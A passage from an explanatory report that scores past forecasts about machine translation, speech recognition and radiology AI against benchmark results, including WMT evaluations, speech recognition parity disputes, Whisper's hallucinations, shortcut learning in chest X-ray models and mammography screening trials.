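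The two replies showed that Microsoft's result depended on judging sentences without context, using raters without professional training and including some source text that was too easy, but neither showed that Microsoft had scored its own test wrongly. The organisers of the main annual evaluation, known as WMT, later applied the same lessons to their own tests.

### Results since 2024

The WMT organisers collect recent texts, have professionals translate them, and compare these with machine translations. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, judged the best English-to-Spanish output close to flawless. Human translations were still in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs that year.

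The organisers made the next round harder by using whole documents, taking only texts originally written in the source language, and choosing news, social media and speech that they expected to be difficult. Professional annotators marked errors and then scored each passage from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025) that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, ranked first or tied for first among the machines in 14 of 16 language pairs. It matched or beat the human translation in 10 pairs. Human translations were in the top group for only 6 of the 15 pairs that had one.

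| From English to | Best machine score | Score of the human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 94.2 | 88.7 |
| Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Bhojpuri (India and Nepal) | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Maasai (Kenya) | 9.8 | 9.6 |

Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because each language had its own annotators. A machine that outscores the human translation has outscored only one translator working for this test. The organisers warn that their human translations contain errors and are not checked the way a published book or a sworn translation is.

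Maasai has very little text, and the systems' output was largely unusable. They often answered in Swahili. But the human translation did no better, and Maasai annotators agreed with one another less than those for any other language, so the scores are weak evidence of how far the machines fall short of a good translator. In Egyptian Arabic, many systems drifted into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety that dominates Arabic text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 60.6, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nearly matched the human translation. Both mistakes look like distribution shift, with the system falling back on the nearest variety common in its training data.

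Bhojpuri shows that a language with little translated text can still do well. Its closeness to Hindi, which has far more text, probably helps.

Speech was the hardest type of text, probably because systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. In Estonian, the best system averaged 71.0 on speech and 96.8 on fiction. Fiction got the highest scores overall, but this does not show that machines can translate literature. The English fiction was two chapters of one amateur story, the organisers had not selected it for difficulty, and a scoring method based on marking errors can give top marks to a translation that has lost the author's voice. The test included no legal text, so the results do not show whether anyone could rely on an unchecked translation of a contract.

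Average scores also hide the failures that matter most here. For *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) invited people around the world to submit passages that current systems mistranslate. By September 2026 they had accepted 3,456 examples in 109 languages. For an example to qualify, at least eight of ten leading systems had to mistranslate it, and a second speaker of the languages had to agree that a good human translator could get it right. Each example came with written rules describing the mistake, such as which meaning of a word is correct, and an AI model checked translations against those rules.

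On the hardest text examples, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 40%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about a third. Google Translate passed 1% to 4%, depending on the checker. The contributors picked the examples for being hard, and needed about ten attempts on average to find one that qualified, so these figures don't estimate how often an ordinary translation goes wrong.

### Ambiguous sentences now

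"The box was in the pen" is no longer a useful test of a current model. Textbooks and articles have explained the sentence for more than sixty years, so a model trained on them may have learned the answer. New sentences of the same kind are better evidence, and the benchmark has many. Words with several meanings account for 946 of its difficulty labels, one of the largest groups.

One example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for "nurse" is feminine, but a reader knows that holders of a men's record are men and picks another word. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the feminine word. As in Bar-Hillel's example, the right choice depends on a simple inference from common knowledge, because the word "nurses" doesn't indicate gender.

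The models can usually draw that inference when something prompts them to. When Zouhar and colleagues gave models the written rules along with the text, the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. Some of that gain is trivial, because a rule may state the right meaning outright. But when the models had to write their own rules before translating, the rate reached only 13.0%. They mostly failed to notice that a sentence contained a trap. Bar-Hillel had expected the machine to lack the knowledge, but today's models seem to have more trouble using it at the right moment.

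In a later human check, the gap was smaller than the automatic scores suggest. Fluent annotators who did not see the rules gave the human translations 81.4 out of 100 and Gemini's 77.0. Once they saw the rules, the figures were 90.8 and 68.1. So bilingual readers will miss a good share of these errors unless someone points them out, which is less of a concern for casual use than for a medical leaflet.

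### Translated text or text in general?

The best translation systems of 2025 and 2026 are general language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text in many languages, most of it without translations. The WMT results allow a rough comparison with NLLB, which Meta built specifically for translation and trained mainly on paired sentences in about 200 languages. In 2025, NLLB scored 75.6 in Bhojpuri, against 94.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scores were 53.5 against 94.2 in Serbian and 24.1 against 77.6 in Icelandic. On the 2026 benchmark, NLLB passed 1% to 2% of the examples.

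This gap cannot be attributed to general text alone. Gemini is almost certainly much larger than NLLB, can read a whole document rather than one sentence at a time, and has had years of further engineering. The web pages that general models learn from also include plenty of translations, in proportions their developers do not publish. Many of the systems entered for WMT are general models further trained on paired text. The evidence does support the narrower claim that paired text alone had left many failures that a change of method and much broader training text then removed.

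Some recent gains needed no new text. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had a language model produce a series of candidate translations, each meant to improve on the earlier ones, and then had models compare the candidates in pairs and vote. On the 2025 test material, this clearly beat scoring each candidate separately. The improvement comes from using more computation on each sentence.

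### How the forecasts did

Dostert's forecast only just qualifies as "partly delivered". Computers now convert meaning in important areas of many languages, as he said they would, but they did so decades after 1959 and by learning from text instead of following rules. A government that had planned around his dates would have been badly misled. ALPAC's opposite forecast, that useful machine translation was not in immediate prospect, was right.

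Bar-Hillel said that fully automatic, high-quality translation would not come in the foreseeable future, and he was right for about half a century, which is long enough to justify the phrase. He was wrong to add that no imaginable program could resolve a sentence like his. Systems have outscored professional translators on whole documents, which they could not have done without telling the senses of common words apart. As he predicted, matching neighbouring words was not enough. Engineers never wrote the encyclopedia he thought was needed, but models learned a usable substitute from text. The verdict is "partly delivered" because the few percent that he thought no effort could solve have kept shrinking, but the best systems still make mistakes on sentences like the one about the nurses.

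The 2018 parity claim described what Microsoft's system could already do, so the date test does not apply. The system reached the stated level on the stated test but fell short on whole documents and on text originally written in Chinese. The claim is also "partly delivered", because the performance held only in narrower conditions than "human parity" suggests. Data accounted for much of that performance, but the team also used new training methods, some of which let the network learn from text in only one language.

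A stronger form of the claim has since come true in the opposite direction, from English into Chinese. In 2025, ten systems scored higher than the professional translation on whole documents originally written in English. The Chinese annotators agreed with one another only weakly, so the order of those ten means little, and a system with a high average can still make an occasional serious mistake. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that such mistakes are why the public still distrusts machine translation, since "one critical failure is enough to break user trust".

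## Did speech recognition reach human accuracy with more recordings?

In 2003, Roger Moore estimated in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* how much recorded speech a recogniser would need to match a human listener. Unlike most forecasts about translation, his included numbers, so it can be checked closely against later systems.

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system substituted, dropped or wrongly added, divided by the number of words spoken. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, compared people and machines on six collections of speech and found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors. On strings of read digits, listeners got 0.009% of the strings wrong and the best machine got 0.72% wrong, 80 times as many.

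### Moore's extrapolation

Moore took his data from Lori Lamel and colleagues, who had trained a recogniser for broadcast news on increasing amounts of speech. Its word error rate was 26.4% with 8 hours of speech, 24.3% with 28, 22.4% with 76 and 21.0% with 140. Moore noticed that these points lie close to a straight line when the hours are plotted on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in data lowers the error rate by about the same number of percentage points.

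The error fell by 5.4 points as the data grew 17.5-fold, from 8 to 140 hours. That is about 4.3 points per tenfold increase in data.

Moore then made a rough estimate that people hear about 1,000 hours of speech by the age of two, 10,000 by ten and 150,000 by eighty. The estimate for the adult years assumes two hours of conversation and 3.7 hours of radio or television a day. A ten-year-old understands speech well, so 10,000 hours seems to be enough for a person.

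Going from 140 to 10,000 hours is 1.85 tenfold steps, which would cut the error by about 8 points, to 13%. Moore did the same calculation with other curves from Lamel's group and got 10% to 20%. At 4.3 points per step, eliminating the 21% error at 140 hours would take 4.8 steps, or nearly 10 million hours of recordings. His other curves gave lower figures, the lowest about 600,000 hours. That range equals 4 to 70 human lifetimes of listening.

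The straight line is optimistic because it eventually falls below zero, which an error rate cannot do. A power law through the same first and last points has a b of only 0.08 and would still give an error rate of 8% to 9% at 10 million hours.

Moore concluded from these figures that more data alone would not bring recognisers to human levels, and called for a method that would change the slope. Four years later, Scharenborg (2007) made the same forecast in *Reaching over the gap*, writing that performance was levelling off below the human level and that more training data would not bring it even close.

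### Telephone calls and the parity claims

Older recognisers described each speech sound with a mixture of bell curves. Around 2010, researchers began to replace these mixtures with neural networks of many layers. Radford and colleagues (2022) report in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* that the early gains depended on the amount of data. With 3 hours of training speech, the networks only matched the old method, but on a much larger set of telephone calls they cut the error by 30%.

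The best-known test of the period is Switchboard, in which pairs of strangers talk on the telephone about a set topic. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) lists the best error rates as 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000, 15.2% in a 2004 evaluation that marked the peak of the old method, and 8.0% in 2015.

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, measured human accuracy by adding the test recordings to the weekly batch that Microsoft sent to a commercial transcription firm. One transcriber typed each recording and a second corrected the transcript, and neither knew about the experiment. The transcribers heard the same short, separate segments as the machine. The test also included CallHome, a set of calls between friends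 and relatives.

IBM thought the human error rates looked high. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) hired three transcribers with good records, had a fourth check their work, and reported the lowest of the three error rates.

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
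| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Saon and colleagues at IBM found that machines had not quite matched human accuracy on Switchboard, and they called parity on CallHome "a distant dream". They also pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training data. The system had no such advantage on CallHome. Only 15 of the roughly 1,975 hours of training speech came from CallHome, so the test calls differed from most of the speech the system was trained on. Careful listeners handled that difference easily.

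Microsoft's researchers replied in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017). Their system had a higher error rate on the four speakers it had not trained on, 7.5% against 5.9%, but so did the human transcribers, 7.7% against 6.0%. Those four were probably just harder to understand, although four speakers is a very small sample. IBM's transcribers had apparently been able to hear whole conversations on CallHome, which helps with unfamiliar names and habits of speech. Stolcke and Droppo also asked how much effort the human benchmark should include, since more transcribers, or transcribers who confer, would do better still.

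Scoring accounts for a large share of these error rates. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, had a linguist correct the official Switchboard transcripts, stopped the scoring software from counting a contraction such as "I'm" as two words, and left out sounds such as "uh-huh". The error of a later IBM system fell from 4.6% to 2.3% without any change to the system. The two most accurate paid transcription services scored 4.3% and 4.8%. About half of the IBM system's measured error therefore came from the test, and more training speech could not have removed it.

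The 2016 claim of human parity was partly correct. Microsoft's system matched ordinary commercial transcription in the stated conditions, and a later system clearly beat those services on Switchboard. But careful transcribers still made far fewer mistakes on CallHome, and both tests kept the two ends of each call on separate channels, which makes transcription easier.

New recordings probably contributed little to the fall in the error rate from 15.2% to 5.8%, because the roughly 2,000 hours of training speech came from public collections of the 1990s and early 2000s. New neural networks, faster computers and better models of which words are likely to come next probably contributed more. The 2004 evaluation used somewhat different material, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

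### From 680,000 hours to 13 million

OpenAI's Whisper, described by Radford and colleagues, was the first real test of the quantities of data Moore had discussed. It learned from about 680,000 hours of audio in many languages, paired with transcripts already on the internet. The team also trained a medium-sized version of the model on smaller portions of the data. The third column of the table extends Moore's line of 4.3 points per tenfold increase to the same number of hours.

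| Hours of training audio | Whisper, English error | Moore's line | Whisper, error in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 15.0% | 92.4% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 13.7% | 72.7% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 12.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 11.1% | 45.0% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 9.7% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 5.0% | 29.2% |

The English column averages 12 collections of varied difficulty, while Moore's line describes broadcast news, and Whisper's hours include other languages, so the error rates can't be compared directly, but the shapes of the curves can. English error fell by about 27 points per tenfold increase in hours up to 13,621 hours, by about 6 from there to 54,486, and by less than 1 after that. The new method did change the slope, as Moore had asked, but with the largest amounts of data the curve is flatter than the one he found discouraging.

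Radford and colleagues suggest that the gains from more data may have flattened because their models were too small and too briefly trained to use it all, or because extra data had nearly stopped helping in English. Their comparison with people fits the second explanation, since purely human transcription services beat Whisper by less than one percentage point on 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings.

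Data still mattered a great deal outside English. A language's error rate halved with every sixteenfold increase in its training audio, and the amount of audio explained most of the difference in error rates between languages. Most languages had less than 1,000 hours.

The variety of the recordings mattered as well. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, an earlier model tuned on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Both got 2.7% of the words wrong on LibriSpeech's cleaner recordings. Across 13 other sets of recordings, wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. The models also differ in design, but the result is good evidence that training on varied recordings reduces the damage from distribution shift.

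Whisper's results also contradicted a forecast from Baidu. In 2015 Baidu reported that its Deep Speech 2 system had an error rate of 5.3% on LibriSpeech, against 5.8% for people, and suspected that a generic system had little room to improve further on clean read speech. By 2021 the best result was 1.4%, but that system had trained on LibriSpeech, and the forecast made an exception for systems adapted to the material. Whisper had not trained on LibriSpeech, and it reached 2.5%.

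The largest training sets have since passed Moore's upper figure. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025), a survey of audio models, reports that Kimi-Audio, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was trained on more than 13 million hours of audio. That audio is varied, and the model does much more than transcribe. Error rates are still not near zero. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues maintain a public ranking, described in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), that had 86 systems on 27 March 2026. On short English recordings, the best system had an average error rate of 5.42%, and Whisper's large-v3 version had 7.44%. The lowest error rate on longer recordings was 7.32%.

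The number of training hours is now a poor guide to a system's rank. NVIDIA's Parakeet v2 trained on about 120,000 hours, less than a fifth of Whisper's original total, and averages 6.05% in the same ranking. *OLMoASR* (2025) started with 3 million hours from the internet and trained on only the best million. *ConvexLLM* (2026) reports that a model adapted with at most 271,000 hours outscored Kimi-Audio on a test of spoken assistants, although the two models' totals cover different stages of training.

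Moore's main forecast, that recognisers would not approach human accuracy without a method that changed how fast error fell with more data, came true. The old method levelled off, and a new one got past that level with about a fifth of the speech a ten-year-old has heard. His figure of 10% to 20% error at 10,000 hours also looks reasonable next to Whisper's 14.4% at 13,621 hours, although the method and tests differ. His straight-line estimates of the hours needed for near-zero error were almost certainly too low. They describe the old method, which nobody trained on that much speech, but even the new one has not reached near-zero error with millions of hours.

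Scharenborg was right that speech recognition needed a change of approach. But once the approach had changed, larger and more varied training sets brought systems close to the accuracy of ordinary professional transcription on many kinds of recording, which she had not expected more data to do.

### Hannun's objections

In *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, Awni Hannun (2017) thought the parity claims were far too broad. He compared them to judging a self-driving car by its performance in one town on a sunny day without traffic. The Switchboard recordings have native speakers, little background noise and a separate microphone for each person. He wrote that recognisers still had trouble with accents, noise and people talking at once, and that they made more serious mistakes of meaning than people did.

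Noise has largely stopped being a problem for clear, read speech. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) compared speech recognition models with 20 people on sentences mixed with noise, which ranged from a tenth of the voice's power to nearly twice as much. The people could replay each recording and got 85.6% of the words right, while Parakeet v2 got 95.0% and a recent Whisper model 94.1%. Two older models trained mainly on cleaner speech got 58.2% and 70.2%, although they had matched people on the same sentences without noise. These hard cases did yield to more and noisier data, together with better models.

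People still do better than recognisers in other kinds of noise. In *Moravec's Paradox* (2025), listeners understood about 80% of key words when the noise was as loud as the voice, while a current recogniser had an error rate above 80% in heavy noise. That study had only nine volunteers. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested speech damaged by the digital compression and transmission errors of emergency radio. People beat Google's recogniser in every condition and generally beat Whisper, which did better only with one type of compression and short bursts of errors. Such radio speech is probably rare in training data, so the result may be another case of distribution shift.

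Speech recognition still fails most clearly when people talk over each other across a room. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviews two competitions in which systems had to transcribe dinner parties, interviews and office meetings from distant microphones and work out who said what. The lowest error on one set of office meetings was about 11%. On a set from 2005, the best published systems still got more than about 20% wrong. Whisper's reported error on that 2005 set was 16.9% when each speaker wore a headset and 36.4% when one microphone recorded the same meetings from a distance.

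A recogniser here has to count the speakers, decide when each is talking, separate the voices, and then recognise the words. An error at any step can cause errors in the later ones. All the teams used large models already trained on huge amounts of speech, but they still separated the voices with an older signal-processing technique because neural networks were not reliable enough at it. More recordings of single speakers do little to improve voice separation.

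As Hannun pointed out, word error rate counts errors equally, whether or not they change the meaning. If someone says "let's meet up Tuesday", the transcripts "let's meet up today" and "let's meet Tuesday" both have one error in four words, but only the first would make you miss the meeting. Later evidence supports his doubts about the measure and suggests it can understate how useful a system is. When Cornell and colleagues had language models summarise transcripts of office meetings, systems with more than 50% error led to summaries roughly as good as those from the best system, which had 11%. The language models could often infer what people had meant, though this wouldn't help a lawyer who needs the exact words.

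Hannun wrote about accents that more training data "likely won't solve this problem on its own", because American English alone needed more than 5,000 transcribed hours and nobody could collect that much for every accent. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft all made more errors for African American speakers than for white ones. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), which reviews this work, attributes the gap to training data mainly from white speakers of standard American English. It also reports that systems often miss the "be" that marks a habit in African American English, as in "she be working".

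Whisper's broader data helped. On CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African American speakers, its error rate was 16.2%, against 35.6% for wav2vec 2.0. Whisper still did much worse on CORAAL than on most other long recordings. With every refinement enabled, its error rate was 19.1% on full CORAAL interviews and 3.5% on full TED talks. Part of this gap must arise because the interviews are casual and the talks rehearsed, so the gap overstates the effect of dialect. But *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of research across several disciplines, found broad agreement that recognisers still make disproportionately many errors on these speakers' speech.

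Hannun's forecast has partly come true. As he expected, the gap remains despite an enormous increase in data. His reason holds up less well, because training Whisper on text that was already online avoided most of the cost of transcription, and errors on dialect fell by about half.

### Words that nobody spoke

Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences that nobody said, a serious failure that was not on Hannun's list and that the newer method made worse. The second half of the model works like a language model guided by the audio, and it keeps producing likely words even when the audio contains no speech.

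Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran more than 13,000 clips of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder, through Whisper. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were potentially harmful, such as by describing violence. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused longer. A hospital that transcribes thousands of conversations would regularly encounter these errors, and someone reading the transcript could not spot them.

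Hallucination rates are much higher when a recording contains no speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) found that Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 26 of 42 recordings of an empty room and for 97% of 600 music clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites another test in which the same model produced text for 40.3% of non-speech clips, so the rate depends heavily on the sounds and on what counts as an error. Three newer Chinese recognisers also produced text for 25% to 29% of noise-only files in tests reported by *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026).

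More speech of the usual kind is unlikely to stop speech recognizers from inventing or looping text, because builders cut their training recordings to the parts where someone is talking, which hides the problem. Zolkepli found that podcast and YouTube clips cut this way triggered such text 0.41% of the time, while uncut YouTube clips triggered it 54.7% of the time.

Targeted data works better, but it can make a model miss real speech. A Malay version of Whisper, trained with added recordings that contained no speech, wrote words for only 16.7% of the empty-room recordings. It also became more likely to write nothing at all, and recovered only 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for the original.

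Zolkepli therefore added both sounds without speech and synthetic recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". The best resulting model wrote words for one of the 42 empty-room recordings and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. On a harder set of real recordings without voices, it still wrote words for 47.8%, down from 99.9%.

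## Did deep learning overtake radiologists as predicted?

Roger Moore doubted that recordings alone would bring machines up to the level of a human listener. By contrast, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, was sure in 2016 that data would enable machines to outperform radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He was speaking at a conference that Data Skeptic identifies as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence.

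*Is the Singularity Near?* quotes Hinton as saying, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, would outperform radiologists in five years or less, since it would "get a lot more experience". He then hedged, saying, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

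Hinton's prediction was about data, because a neural network's experience consists of the scans it trains on. He claimed that software would read images better than radiologists and that the world needed no new radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, thinks only the first claim fell within Hinton's expertise. Gans recalls no pushback from Rich Sutton or Yoshua Bengio, the AI researchers on stage with Hinton.

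In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. Two months later, in an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said he had expected AI to interpret most medical images within about five years, "with radiologists just checking up on them". He thought he had been wrong "by about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession is.

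The advice to stop training radiologists concerned the whole job, so this clarification doesn't justify it. It also changes the forecast about images. In 2016 Hinton compared software's performance with doctors', whereas the 2025 version describes how hospitals divide up the work. The 2016 wording is the one to score, and even its later date has passed. A commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* put the end of the ten years at November 2026.

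### What a network learns from labelled scans

A computer stores a chest X-ray as a grid of brightness values. Developers train a neural network on many X-rays, each labeled with the diseases it shows. The network gives each disease a score between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the network to raise the score for X-rays with the disease and lower it for the others. The developers then choose a threshold above which a score counts as a positive finding. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients, which raises sensitivity, but also flags more healthy ones, which lowers specificity.

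Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect system gets 1.

Paying doctors to label X-rays is expensive, so in 2017 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) used a program to extract labels from radiologists' existing reports. The resulting dataset, ChestX-ray14, contains 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labeled for 14 findings, but many of the labels were wrong.

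Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford published *CheXNet* (2017), a network trained on this collection, about a year after Hinton's talk. The network and four radiologists checked the same 420 X-rays for pneumonia. The researchers had no independent proof of which patients were ill, so they scored each reader against the answers of the others. Their score, F1, combines the share of pneumonia cases a reader finds with the share of the reader's positive findings that are right. The network got 0.435, and the radiologists averaged 0.387.

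The paper's title called this "radiologist-level" detection, and the result came well within Hinton's five years. But both scores are low, because the readers often disagreed about which X-rays showed pneumonia. The radiologists had only one frontal image per patient and no medical history. The test X-rays also came from the same hospital as the training ones, which turned out to matter a great deal.

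### Why early results did not carry over

John Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, trained a similar network on X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of the NIH's. A network could therefore score well by recognising the hospital. Zech's group trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time, helped by details such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. Ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

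More data from the same two hospitals would not have helped, because it would have contained the same link between Mount Sinai and pneumonia. It did help when the researchers selected X-rays so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals. The network then did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on.

A second problem is that a good overall score can conceal worse results for some patients, even within a single hospital's data. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined how well a network trained on ChestX-ray14 detected a collapsed lung. Doctors treat this condition by putting a drainage tube into the chest, and about 80% of the positive test X-rays already showed a tube. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall and 0.94 for patients with a tube, but 0.77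 for those without one, who are the patients who still need a diagnosis.

More of the same data might have helped here, but slowly, because only about one in five new positive examples would have shown an untreated lung. The rest would have kept training the network to find tubes. Collecting untreated cases on purpose would have been far more efficient, as it was for the driving situations that Li Auto's researchers targeted.

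*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, by Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (2021), describes an extreme case. Early in the pandemic, researchers often took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Networks trained on these images were nearly perfect on X-rays from the same sources and much worse on others. They relied partly on text markers near the edge of the image and on the position of the patient's shoulders. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a network uses a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

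No amount of such data would have removed the shortcut, because the source would still have predicted the label in every new example. The remedy was to collect data on infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals. In all of these studies, a distribution shift exposed the problem, but the way researchers had put the training data together caused it.

Newer models that combine images with language have similar faults. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that some models can answer questions about an X-ray without relying on it. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested five open models on ChestX-ray14. Two of them missed all 432 collapsed lungs and wrote fluent explanations that listed the signs of a collapsed lung as absent. Two others found 38%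 and 67% of them.

More X-rays might not fix the two failing models. Kale and Bajwa could detect the collapsed lungs from the models' internal signals, even though the models always answered "no". Translation models have a similar weakness with ambiguous sentences.

### Breast screening

The best evidence for Hinton's view comes from mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. In the Swedish trial MASAI, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the other group, commercial software first scored each woman's risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the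 radiologists.

The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* reports that radiologists in the software group had 44% fewer readings to do and found 29% more cancers, without more false alarms. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Some of these are cancers the screening missed.

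*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 1.76 in the control group, or about 82 women against 93. The software group's rate was 12% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if it was no more than 20% worse, and it met that standard. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the software group and 73.8% in the control group, a larger difference than chance would easily explain, and specificity was 98.5% in both.

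MASAI is strong evidence that software plus one radiologist can replace two radiologists for most mammograms. It doesn't show that software reads better than a radiologist, because at least one radiologist read every scan.

The developers had trained, validated and tested the software on more than 200,000 scans. Breast screening probably suits this approach unusually well. Clinics everywhere take mammograms in much the same way, the software has to answer one main question, and biopsies provide far better labels than those a program extracts from old reports.

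### One model for 146 findings

A radiologist who opens an abdominal CT scan has to check every organ for anything unusual. But for most of the decade after Hinton's talk, developers built a separate model for each disease. One, from Alibaba's research institute DAMO, looks for pancreatic cancer on a type of CT scan where doctors can hardly see it. In a review of 20,530 patients, it found 31 lesions that doctors had missed, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese news report. But building a model for each new disease took two or three years. At two years each, one team would need 292 years to cover 146 findings.

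In September 2026 DAMO and a hospital of Zhejiang University published a single model that covers 146 findings. *RADAR* describes how the model learned from more than 400,000 abdominal CT scans and the reports doctors had already written about them, with no manual labelling. Earlier attempts to learn from whole reports had worked badly on abdominal scans, because the abnormalities are small and models learned shortcuts. Radiologists check one organ at a time, so DAMO's engineers had the model locate each organ and match it with the part of the report about that organ.

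RADAR's average AUC was 0.913 on 39,160 examinations from its home hospital and about 0.895 at eight outside centres. The outside centres covered fewer findings, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the drop is much smaller than the one Zech's group measured. On scans from 300 patients, RADAR did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists from 14 institutions, including all 15 junior radiologists, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026).

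This result comes closest to what Hinton predicted, and it arrived about two months before his ten years ran out. But the radiologists didn't have the medical history and laboratory results they would normally use, and an average over 146 findings can hide a complete failure on one of them.

Hinton was right that software could get far more experience than a radiologist. An experienced radiologist needs 20 to 30 minutes to read an abdominal CT, so reading 400,000 of them would take roughly 65 to 100 working years. But the extra experience became useful only after DAMO found a way to train software on ordinary reports, much as Whisper could use transcripts that were already online. The software also needed many times as much experience as the doctors it overtook, so it still has trouble with rare diseases.

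### General-purpose models on difficult scans

The general models used in chatbots started much further behind. For *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, each with a single diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. Four radiologists, four trainees and five AI models tried to diagnose each one. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) added a newer model.

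| Reader | Score on the 50 cases |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, average of three runs with more reasoning | 57% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, web version | 51% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

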